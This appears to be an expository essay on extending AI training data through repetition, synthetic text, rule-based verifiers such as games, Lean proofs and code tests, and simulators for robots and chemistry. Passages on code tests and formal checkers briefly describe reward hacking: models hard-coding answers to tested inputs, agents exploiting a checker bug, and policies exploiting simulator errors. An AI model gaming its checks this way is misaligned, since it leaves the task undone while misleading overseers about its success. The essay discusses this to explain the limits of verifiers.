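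Real language models lose rare facts and unusual phrasing in a similar way, an effect called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about it in 2024. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that keeping the original data in the training mix prevents it. In the toy example, the rare word can't disappear as long as the first text stays in every training set.

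Kim and colleagues criticise Gerstgrasser's comparisons for matching neither the compute nor the amount of data. Their own experiment tests more strictly whether model-written text can help. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on the 200 million tokens, had it write new text, and trained a second model of the same size on the original tokens and the new text together. The second model was clearly better than the first and about matched 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

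This covers only one round. It shows that model-written text isn't always harmful, but not that a developer could keep getting better results by repeating the process indefinitely.

### Where new information can enter

The second model beat the first without any new information about the world. The text the first model generated depended only on the original corpus, the design of the network and random numbers. The first round of training had left some of the information in the corpus unused, and another round recovered part of it.

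A closed loop of this kind can't supply facts that the corpus neither states nor implies. For example, if no document contains a clue to last year's rainfall in Lima, rewriting the documents a thousand times won't reveal it. A model can still work out consequences of the text that nobody wrote down, such as a theorem that follows from known axioms, but finding them may take a lot of compute.

In the megadoc experiments, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the documents and may well have added facts that the originals lacked. Meta trained the earlier Llama 3 on 75,000 times as many tokens as the experiment's fixed corpus contains. Kim's group argue that added facts don't explain all of the gain, partly because more capable student models benefited more. To settle the question, they would need to train the rewriting model on the same corpus, but a model trained on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow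 instructions. A company that has already trained its best model on most of the usable web may have no more knowledgeable model to do the rewriting.

Selecting among a model's answers can also add information. If someone picks the best of 100 answers, the choice carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. This information is new if it reflects something the model hasn't learned, such as a human expert's knowledge or the results of a program that tests the answers against exact rules. If the model judges its own answers without an outside check, selection may still help it use what it has learned, but it adds no new information.

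### How far a corpus can stretch

Chai and Xiong found that repetition alone makes text worth about three to six times its size. Strong weight decay and ensembles added a factor of nearly four in Kim's experiments, and rewriting the text added a factor of up to 1.8. Multiplying these factors gives about 10 to 40, but they come from different experiments and probably overlap. Weight decay, for instance, helps largely by making repetition less harmful. For small models, a reasonable guess is that these methods together make text worth ten times its size.

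With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the single-pass optimum, using about 7,000 times the compute. By their formula, that many passes are worth as much as one pass over 12 to 16 times as much distinct text. The average compute elasticity over this range is about 0.3, less than the 0.5 that growing models need, and it falls to zero as the value of repeating the text reaches its limit.

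Ten times the effective text would also delay the shortage by only 2.8 years if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year and human text grows by 5 per cent a year. The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already includes an allowance for repetition. If that allowance is threefold, as in the earlier example, the delay is only about a year and a half.

For the largest models, the gain could be much smaller or somewhat larger. Kim's group expect their savings to persist with more text, because the curves for their methods fall at similar rates. But they fitted those curves to corpora of only 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is more than 9,000 times as large as their biggest.

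## Games, mathematics and code: data made from rules

A model eventually learns all it can from a fixed text, however often a developer repeats or rewrites it, but a computer can keep generating new data from exact rules. The rules of chess fit on a few pages but allow about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and a computer can generate as many of them as it has time for.

Turning rules into training data takes two programs. One generates tasks, such as positions to play or equations to solve. The other, the verifier, checks whether an answer is right. Human graders can't reliably judge moves that are better than their own, but a program that applies the rules of chess can identify checkmate however strong the players are. An exact verifier can therefore label answers that nobody knew before, while an approximate simulator can't do this reliably.

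### How AlphaZero produces its own training data

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. **Network.** A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
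2. **Search.** The program tries out 800 continuations from the position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of tries that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
3. **Self-play.** The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
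4. **Retraining.** The training program adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π. The next games use the new network.

Retraining minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the parameters θ small, much like weight decay.

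The search looks ahead, so π usually favours better moves than p does. The program improves as the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 800 tries to find.

DeepMind used 5,000 AI chips to play AlphaZero's training games and only 64 newer ones to train its network. In nine hours, the 5,000 chips produced 44 million games of chess. At 40 milliseconds a move, with one game at a time on each chip, that is about 4 billion positions, or roughly one in 10^37 of those that the rules allow. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

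Twice as many chips could have generated about twice as many chess games in the same time, so their compute elasticity is close to 1. The games also stay useful, because in self-play the opponent improves along with the player. Self-play can still miss whole kinds of positions, as the successful attack on the Go program KataGo showed.

Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* warns against expecting the same success elsewhere. Chess and Go games are short, take little computing power to simulate exactly and usually produce a winner, and a player has only about 35 possible moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go. DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human games to get started. In Diplomacy, where players have to cooperate, a program that learned only from self-play did badly with people because it hadn't learned their conventions.

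### Rewarding language models for checkable answers

Language models can learn from rules too. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, has it write several solutions and rewards the correct ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 mathematics problems in each training step, with 16 attempts at each.

In the simplest version, a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, without needing any worked solutions.

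Educating Silicon originally said that this required grading the individual steps of a solution. A few weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that rewarding the final answer was enough. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The compute used for reinforcement learning has since risen quickly, and OpenAI increased it more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

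### How little information one reward carries

If a model passes a task with probability p, one pass-or-fail result carries this much information on average, in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50 per cent, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. At 1 per cent, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. The model therefore needs about 12 attempts at the harder task to get as much information as it gets from one attempt at the easier task.

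The last column of the table shows how often all 16 attempts in a group get the same reward. When they do, every attempt scores zero after the subtraction, so the model learns nothing from that group.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 85% |

An attempt can be 10,000 tokens long and still receive only one reward. At the loss in the earlier worked example, ordinary text of that length carries about 27,000 bits. Nearly all of those bits are unpredictable, but a better model could have predicted about 900 of them. This comparison understates the value of reinforcement learning a little, because one bit about whether a whole method works may be more useful than many bits about word choice.

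AlphaZero largely avoids this problem. Its two sides are equally strong, so the outcome of a game is usually uncertain, and the search gives the network a target for every move as well as for the final result.

### Falling returns from more attempts

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

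R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on new problems, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C is compute, C_mid is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, increasing compute from C_mid to ten times C_mid raises the gain from 50 to 91 per cent of what is possible, and another tenfold increase raises it only to 99 per cent.

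The group's best method had a ceiling of 61 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer had raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and a larger model had a higher ceiling.

Extra compute in these runs was used for more attempts at the same 52,000 or so problems. The number of attempts can grow in proportion to compute, but a problem the model solves 99 per cent of the time provides as little information as one it solves 1 per cent of the time. The elasticity of usable data therefore falls towards zero as the model masters a fixed set of problems. Keeping it near 1 would require a growing supply of problems of the right difficulty.

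Other researchers haven't always found a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) couldn't estimate one reliably because its runs were too short, and used a formula in which each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted formulas with and without a ceiling to two runs, then continued the training to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while the one also trained on coding levelled off. Returns diminish even under the formula without a ceiling, because each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

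### Proofs that a computer can check

Some mathematical problems have answers that are very easy to check. One problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with +1 and −1 in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. Finding one is very hard, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

Most research problems require a long argument instead. OpenAI tried ten of them in February 2026 and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its attempted proofs were hard to check without expert review.

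Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check such arguments. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. During proof search, the model proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved. A search program can try several steps and go back when it gets stuck. Each finished proof can become training data, and a model improved by training on these proofs can then attempt harder theorems. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early prover that learned to solve some high-school competition problems in Lean.

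Educating Silicon points out that learning to prove theorems is harder than learning a game. Any game that isn't a draw shows which player did better, but a rejected proof doesn't show how to fix it. Lean can detect which step failed, though not whether the overall plan was promising.

Developers can train a model to write good proofs without using Lean. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that the team that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal verification tools. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a later OpenAI model found solutions to ten open problems for roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. The model translated its arguments into formal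 proofs only afterwards, so Lean confirmed the results but didn't guide the search.

### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

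One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture. This implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

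Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* says that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November, both with Lean versions. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

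djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI was therefore not just searching for exceptions to proposed rules.

These results changed some forecasters' minds about AI progress. They show that AI can produce correct answers that no person knew, so human knowledge doesn't limit this kind of data the way it limits human-written text. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is also evidence that models can do more than recombine known methods.

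It is less clear how much of the skill came from training on checked answers. The models almost certainly also learned from a great deal of published mathematics. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI published some details of how it obtained the results, but they don't show how much the model learned from papers and how much it learned by trial and error.

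New proofs also take far more compute than chess games. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 11 problems for each result, so if failures took as long as successes, each result took about 32 hours of computing, including the failed attempts. DeepMind's chips finished more than 1,300 chess games per second. If a developer needs ever harder proofs to keep improving its model, the number of useful proofs will grow more slowly than compute.

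### Why code is only partly rule-based

A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, checks exactly whether the code follows the rules of the programming language. Code can follow those rules and still not do what someone wanted, so developers usually test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers.

Tests check only a small sample of a program's possible inputs. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 pairs of inputs, so even a million tests check almost none of them. A model can pass every test by writing a program that recognises the tested inputs and returns stored answers. A formal proof could cover every input, but someone would first have to state exactly what the program should do. That is difficult for most software, where quality also depends on whether other people can maintain the code and whether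 users like the product.

Small errors in the tests matter most on hard tasks. Suppose that the tests accept every correct program and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model writes a correct program half the time, only about 2 per cent of the rewarded programs are wrong. If it writes a correct program 1 per cent of the time, about 66 per cent of the rewarded programs are wrong:

0.99 × 0.02/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.66

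The model would then mostly learn to fool the tests. Even a formal checker isn't completely safe, since agents exploited a bug at the simulated mathematics conference. A correct checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if the formal statement differs from the question people meant to ask, so someone has to compare the two. This is fairly easy for the zeta-function result, because the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

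Code comes closest to rule-based data when a working program already exists. Genewein and colleagues describe an AI that translated Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. In such a project, the old program provides the right output for almost any input.

### Why training environments need experts

A chess program needs only one set of rules, but a language model needs a separate training environment for each kind of work. Someone has to choose realistic tasks, set up the files and software, write the scoring program and look for ways to score well without doing the task. Once the environment is finished, developers can use compute to run it millions of times.

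If each environment takes an engineer a week, as Mechanize describes, then building as many environments as Khatri's group had training problems would take 1,000 engineers about a year. At an assumed $5,000 per engineer per week, this would cost about $260 million, or 1.4 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. A large AI company could afford that, but finding people who know each job well enough to write good tasks would be harder. Peter McIntyre's company has this problem with prompt injection.

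Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work, a possible way around this, are probably too unstructured for current training methods. They show what an expert did but don't provide a way to score a different attempt.

Models can do some of the work of making environments. A model can write large numbers of mathematics problems and keep those whose answers pass a check. It can also insert a bug into a working program for another model to learn to repair, with the program's original tests as the verifier. These methods work best where a verifier already exists, so in other fields the number of environments still depends mostly on people.

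### Does the skill carry over to tasks without a verifier?

Early evidence that gains in mathematics and code transfer to other tasks was weak. Educating Silicon noted in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and code but hardly any better at writing, where no program can decide which of two essays is right.

A partial solution is to let a model do the grading, since judging is usually easier than writing. Educating Silicon predicts that this will work only for a while, because the model's preferences can drift away from people's.

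Cheng and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

On several tests, especially in mathematics, training made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both success rates, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024.

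To find out why, the group compared the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have used some of these methods if it had given more answers, so this doesn't prove that training created them.

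Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that worked on the training problems. This helps on a new task that needs the same strategies but can hurt on one that needs a strategy that training made less common. If they are right, training on mathematics could help a model write a legal argument that depends on careful deduction but not a sales pitch. A wider range of training environments should then help more than more training on the same kind of problem.

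These models were fairly small and their training runs were short, and larger models may transfer more. OpenAI's olympiad team succeeded with hard-to-verify tasks, which is encouraging, although a proof written in ordinary language still has a definite standard of correctness.

A better test would start with several copies of the same large model and give them different amounts of reinforcement learning, using only tasks that a program can check. Experts would then grade the models' work on tasks far from the training data, such as research plans or business decisions, without knowing which model produced it. If the grades kept rising as training compute grew tenfold and then a hundredfold, rule-based data could make up for shortages in other fields. If they levelled off while mathematics scores kept rising, each field would need its own source of feedback. The test would have to include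 several families of models, since Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same training problems.

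## Simulators and how far they can replace reality

Most of the physical world has no exact rules like those of chess, so developers have to simulate it to generate data about it. *Proc4Gem* (2025), which describes a robot that learned a task from simulated data alone, says that accurate and varied simulations could "convert compute into data". How far this works depends on where a simulator's errors come from.

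### Three kinds of simulator

Some simulators solve equations that scientists have tested, such as those for flowing air or the electrons in a molecule. A computer can rarely solve them exactly, so it divides space into cells and time into short steps, or replaces a hard part of the equations with an approximation. Extra compute allows more runs, and it can also make each run more accurate by allowing smaller cells and better approximations. The remaining error comes from anything smaller than a cell, the approximations, and badly measured starting conditions.

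Robot developers mostly use physics engines, which are hand-written programs designed to run fast. A typical engine treats objects as rigid bodies and describes each with a few numbers, such as its mass and friction. More computing power mainly lets developers run more simulations. It doesn't correct the engine's errors, which come from wrong numbers and from things the engine leaves out, such as the way a cable bends.

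A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings, usually video, to predict what a camera will show after a given action. Nobody has to write down the physics. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the company's world model improves with more training compute. But compute can't add events that the recordings lack. Small errors also build up, because the network bases each predicted frame on the previous ones. If a prediction had a 99 per cent chance of staying right at each step, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of still being right after 100 steps.

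Developers can combine these methods. O'Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, describes two NVIDIA models. With one, a physics engine calculates contacts and distances, and the model only turns the results into realistic camera images. The other predicts the images directly from the positions of a robot's joints. O'Shei considers the first approach far more reliable for testing robots.

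### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Suppose a robot pushes a box, which slides 100 cm on average. In a simulator with slightly too little friction, it slides 105 cm. Individual pushes vary by about 20 cm in both cases. The average of n simulated pushes then has a typical error, in centimetres, of

√(5² + 20²/n)

The typical error is 5.4 cm for 100 simulated pushes and 5.0 cm for 10,000. More runs shrink the random part of the error, but the 5 cm from the wrong friction stays. The average of 16 real pushes also has a typical error of 5 cm, so it is at least as accurate as the average of any number of simulated ones.

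*A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021) finds a similar pattern in networks that train on artificial examples first and then on a fixed number of real ones:

error = D/n^α + C

Here n is the number of artificial examples, and D and α describe how quickly adding examples reduces the error. C is the transfer gap, the error that would remain with unlimited examples.

In *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (2024), Minami, Hayashi and colleagues tested this law on polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. They simulated the moving atoms of about 70,000 polymers, trained networks on the results and then adjusted the networks with laboratory measurements. For density and refractive index, where the simulation agrees closely with experiment, the error kept falling as they added simulated polymers. For heat capacity, the gains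 slowed after about 10,000. The simulation overestimates heat capacity because it ignores quantum effects, and simulating more polymers the same way doesn't correct that.

The group also varied the number of measured polymers, m, and fitted this formula for density:

error = (0.0192 + 0.338/n^0.265)/m^0.239 + 0.0535

With 71,068 simulated and 601 measured polymers, one more measurement helps as much as 221 more simulations. If the formula holds, unlimited simulation would lower the error from 0.061 to 0.058. Matching that improvement with measurements alone would take about 9,000 measured polymers, 15 times as many as the group had. The exact limit on what simulation can achieve is uncertain, because the group's simpler fit for density, which varied only n, suggested that the error would eventually fall to zero.

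### What a more accurate simulation costs

Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional grid requires 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. The time step usually has to halve too, because otherwise a disturbance could cross more than one cell in a single step and make the calculation unstable. The simulation therefore needs 8 × 2 = 16 times as much compute. Going from cells 8 km wide to cells 1 km wide takes three halvings, which requires 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 times as much compute.

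With many methods, halving the cell width cuts the grid error to a quarter. A developer with more compute can use it for more runs or more accurate ones. The best balance is for the number of runs to grow with the square root of compute. For example, 10,000 times the compute would allow 100 times as many runs, each using 100 times as much compute, and both the random error and the grid error would fall tenfold.

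In this case the number of runs has a compute elasticity of 0.5, the lower end of the initial guess for simulated data, although each run also becomes more accurate. This assumes that a finer grid removes all of the simulator's error. If the equations are wrong or incomplete, some error remains no matter how fine the grid is.

Chaotic systems, with their exponentially growing errors, are harder still. If δ is the starting error, Δ the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast and τ the time in which errors double, the forecast is useful for a time

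T = τ × log₂(Δ/δ)

If a temperature error starts at 0.1 degrees, doubles every two days and makes the forecast useless at 3.2 degrees, the forecast stays useful for T = 2 × log₂ 32 = 10 days. Reducing the initial error to 0.01 degrees extends T to 16.6 days, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 6.6 days.

If the starting error came only from the grid, 16 times the compute would cut it to a quarter and add four days. Twenty extra days would take about a million times the compute. But the starting error also depends on measuring instruments, which compute doesn't improve.

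Chaos limits forecasts of particular events more than it limits simulated training data. A model can still learn how storms develop from simulated storms that never happened, as long as they resemble real ones.

### Chemistry data from quantum mechanics

Quantum chemistry shows how much data an equation solver can supply. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, describe more than 140 million calculations that took 6.6 billion core-hours (hours of work by a single processor core), or about 47 core-hours each. Meta ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

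Each calculation uses density functional theory (DFT) to compute the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on every atom. DFT simplifies the quantum equations by working with the overall density of the electrons. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long. A neural network trained on the results can make similar predictions with a small fraction of the compute.

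Chemists often aim for errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two forms of a molecule about fivefold. The most accurate OMol25 model had an average error of 0.80 kcal/mol on molecules whose chemical formulas did not appear in training. The best models had errors below 0.1 kcal/mol when comparing different shapes of the same molecule.

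The networks were much worse at predicting spin gaps, with errors of 5.7 to 10.1 kcal/mol. Spin gaps are the energy differences between certain arrangements of a molecule's electrons, and they matter especially for compounds containing metals. More data also helped less with spin gaps. For one network design, training on 35 times as many calculations reduced the error by 42 per cent on new formulas but by only 24 per cent on spin gaps. The group thinks the networks need a better way to represent charge and spin.

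All of these errors are measured against DFT, not experiments. A network that reproduced the dataset perfectly would still have the errors that come from DFT's approximations. The group chose one of the most accurate versions of DFT and rejected a better kind because it needed too much compute, so more compute could reduce this error too. But more compute would not be enough to determine which molecules are worth simulating. Many of the starting structures, such as measured shapes of proteins, came from laboratory work.

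### From a simulated robot to a real one

A robot's policy is the program that turns what its sensors detect into movements. Developers can train a policy in a simulator, but it usually performs worse on a real robot. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) defines the sim-to-real gap as how much worse the simulator-trained policy does in the real world than the best possible policy would. The paper's theory assumes that one of the training simulators matches the real world exactly.

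Domain randomization is meant to get close to this. The developer randomly varies friction, weight, lighting and other settings during training, so that the policy can handle reality as one more variation. OpenAI used it to train Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube without real training data. The company later closed its robotics division, partly because the necessary data was too difficult to collect (VentureBeat, 2021).

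Randomization covers only what the simulator can represent. Varying the friction of a rigid cable doesn't teach a robot that real cables bend. Very wide variation can also make a policy too cautious. A grip firm enough for the most slippery object might crush a fragile one.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots. Handling objects is harder because simulated contact, soft materials and camera images all differ from the real ones, so developers usually add some real data. Simulation is improving for these tasks too, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables.

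In *SimScale*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got strong results with no real robot demonstrations of the tasks. A two-armed robot had to put a pot on a cooktop, hang a mug on a stand and put a charger in a drawer. For each task, a person gave one demonstration in the simulator. AI agents studied pictures from the internet, wrote programs that generate realistic objects of different shapes, and adapted the demonstration to those objects.

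With 10 sets of objects and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, the policies scored 57.6 per cent on average on real robots. With 160 sets and 16,000 demonstrations, they scored more than 96 per cent on every task. All the real objects in the tests were new to the policies.

In the same study, when the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs for the tasks, they succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time in simulation, but policies trained on their movements almost always failed on real robots. The programs paused at odd moments and often reached for objects that the robot's wrist camera couldn't see, faults that didn't show up in the simulated success rate.

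### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Several studies compare simulated and real robot data. In *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), training on 500 real demonstrations worked better than training on 500 simulated ones, but training on 1,500 simulated ones worked better than the 500 real ones on all four tasks. Three simulated demonstrations were therefore worth at least one real one, a much better ratio than the 221 to 1 for polymers.

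In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), one learning method trained on equal amounts of real and simulated data succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at a difficult task. With five times as much simulated as real data, it succeeded in 80 per cent. Another method never succeeded at that task with any mixture, so the value of simulated data also depends on the learning method.

Mixing simulated and real demonstrations isn't always best. *Zero-HLM* (2026) added simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones for a humanoid robot. The robot succeeded 28 times out of 60 with 400 simulated demonstrations and 32 times out of 60 with 800, a difference that could easily be chance. On one task, 800 simulated demonstrations alone worked better than either mixture, perhaps because the simulated and real images still looked too different.

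*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) helps explain why the benefits level off. Even with ten times as much simulated as real data, the robot's movements in the real world mostly resembled examples from the real data. The simulated examples covered situations missing from the real data, and once those were covered, more simulated examples added little. Policies trained with only ten real demonstrations did poorly no matter how much simulated data was added. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) likewise recommends using both kinds of data but giving more weight to the real data.

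### World models as practice grounds

World models can generate robot data without a hand-built physics engine. 智东西's *清华腾讯RoboticsX港科大联手发布，世界模型能看懂机器人未来动作了* (2026) reports that data from a world model called GeniWorld raised a robot policy's success rate from 40.8 to 69.0 per cent in tests that included new objects, layouts and lighting.

A policy that practises inside a world model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that false predictions can reward actions that wouldn't work in reality. For instance, the baseline world model in *DreamTrue* (2026) sometimes showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Extra training reduced the average error in the model's predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

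Testing policies in a simulator is easier than training them there, because the policy doesn't learn from the simulator's errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated a real-robot benchmark of eight policies inside a world model in 100 GPU-hours, and its ranking closely matched the one from real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies. Its test was somewhat easier, because the world model received each policy's actions in advance and the policies didn't have to react to the predicted images.

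The quality of world models still varies a lot. *BWM* (2026) compares six with a conventional simulator and lists correlations between 0.48 and 0.99. Touch seems difficult for them. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a world model for tasks involving touch had an average correlation of only 0.60 with real results, which rose to 0.89 when training also included the physical state of the scene.

### Levine's objection to substitutes for real data

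Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence (not the Levine who led OMol25), doubts that simulation can replace real data. In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine extends this doubt to other substitutes, such as videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. The essay compares these substitutes to a spork, which is both a spoon and a fork but not very good as either.

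Levine argues that a substitute helps only with behaviour that works in both the substitute and the real setting, and only if the model treats the two alike. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so it transfers less from one to the other. A developer could hide the differences, but this would also make the model worse at noticing details that matter. Levine still accepts substitute data as a supplement to real data.

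In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that pilots learn a lot in simulators. Levine replied that pilots know they will have to fly a real aircraft and practise with that in mind. He said a model that trains on simulated and real data learns two separate tasks, more like someone who plays a flying game to win the game. Levine expects models to use simulation well once they have learned enough from real data, just as language models learned from human text before they could benefit from synthetic text.

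Levine also argues that an AI can rehearse with experience it creates itself but can't learn anything new about the world from it. The argument is convincing for a world model, which has the same limit as a language model training on its own text, but weaker for an equation solver. The information in the equations of quantum mechanics came from experiments long ago, but nobody knew most of the energies in OMol25 until a computer calculated them.

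Readers of the essay raised other objections. One asked how much real data a robot needs, since a tennis player can learn most of the necessary skill in drills before facing strong opponents. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell them from reality. A third noted that language models share skills across many languages and subjects, while robot training often has only two settings, one simulated and one real. A wider variety of settings might make it easier to learn what they have in common.

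The experiments partly support both sides. In the study of pushing, the policies learned different actions for simulated and real scenes, as Levine would expect, but the simulated data still helped. SimScale's results are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the objection, though both of its policies built on earlier training. One used an image network already trained on ordinary photographs, and the other was a previously trained robot model. This fits Levine's view that real data should come first, but it also suggests that each new task may then need little or no real data.

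### How to tell whether a simulator is good enough

Developers usually test a simulator by running the same policies in it and in reality and comparing the success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between the two as a key measure. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) adds the average error in the success rates and the mean maximum rank violation. To calculate the latter, developers find the largest gap in real success rate between each policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these gaps across all policies.

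The right measure depends on what the simulator is for. Suppose three policies succeed 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time in reality:

| Simulator | Predicted success | Average error | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 50%, 70% | 20 points | 0 |
| B | 52%, 68%, 64% | 10 points | 13 points |

Simulator A is better for choosing a policy because it ranks the policies correctly, although its predictions are all too low. Simulator B has a smaller average error but picks the wrong policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) found a milder version of B's problem in an existing world model, which underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight policies correctly, but the comparison was with another simulator, not real robots.

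*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may agree well with reality for those policies but give wrong results for one that enters new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. The test should therefore include policies trained in the simulator, since they have had the most opportunity to learn to exploit its errors.

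A more direct test for training data would be to train policies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and try each on real robots, with objects that nobody used to build or adjust the simulator. Fitting the transfer law to the results would give an estimate of C. If C is lower than the error rate a user can accept, the simulator is good enough for that task. If adding real examples to the largest simulated set then no longer helped, simulation would have replaced them.

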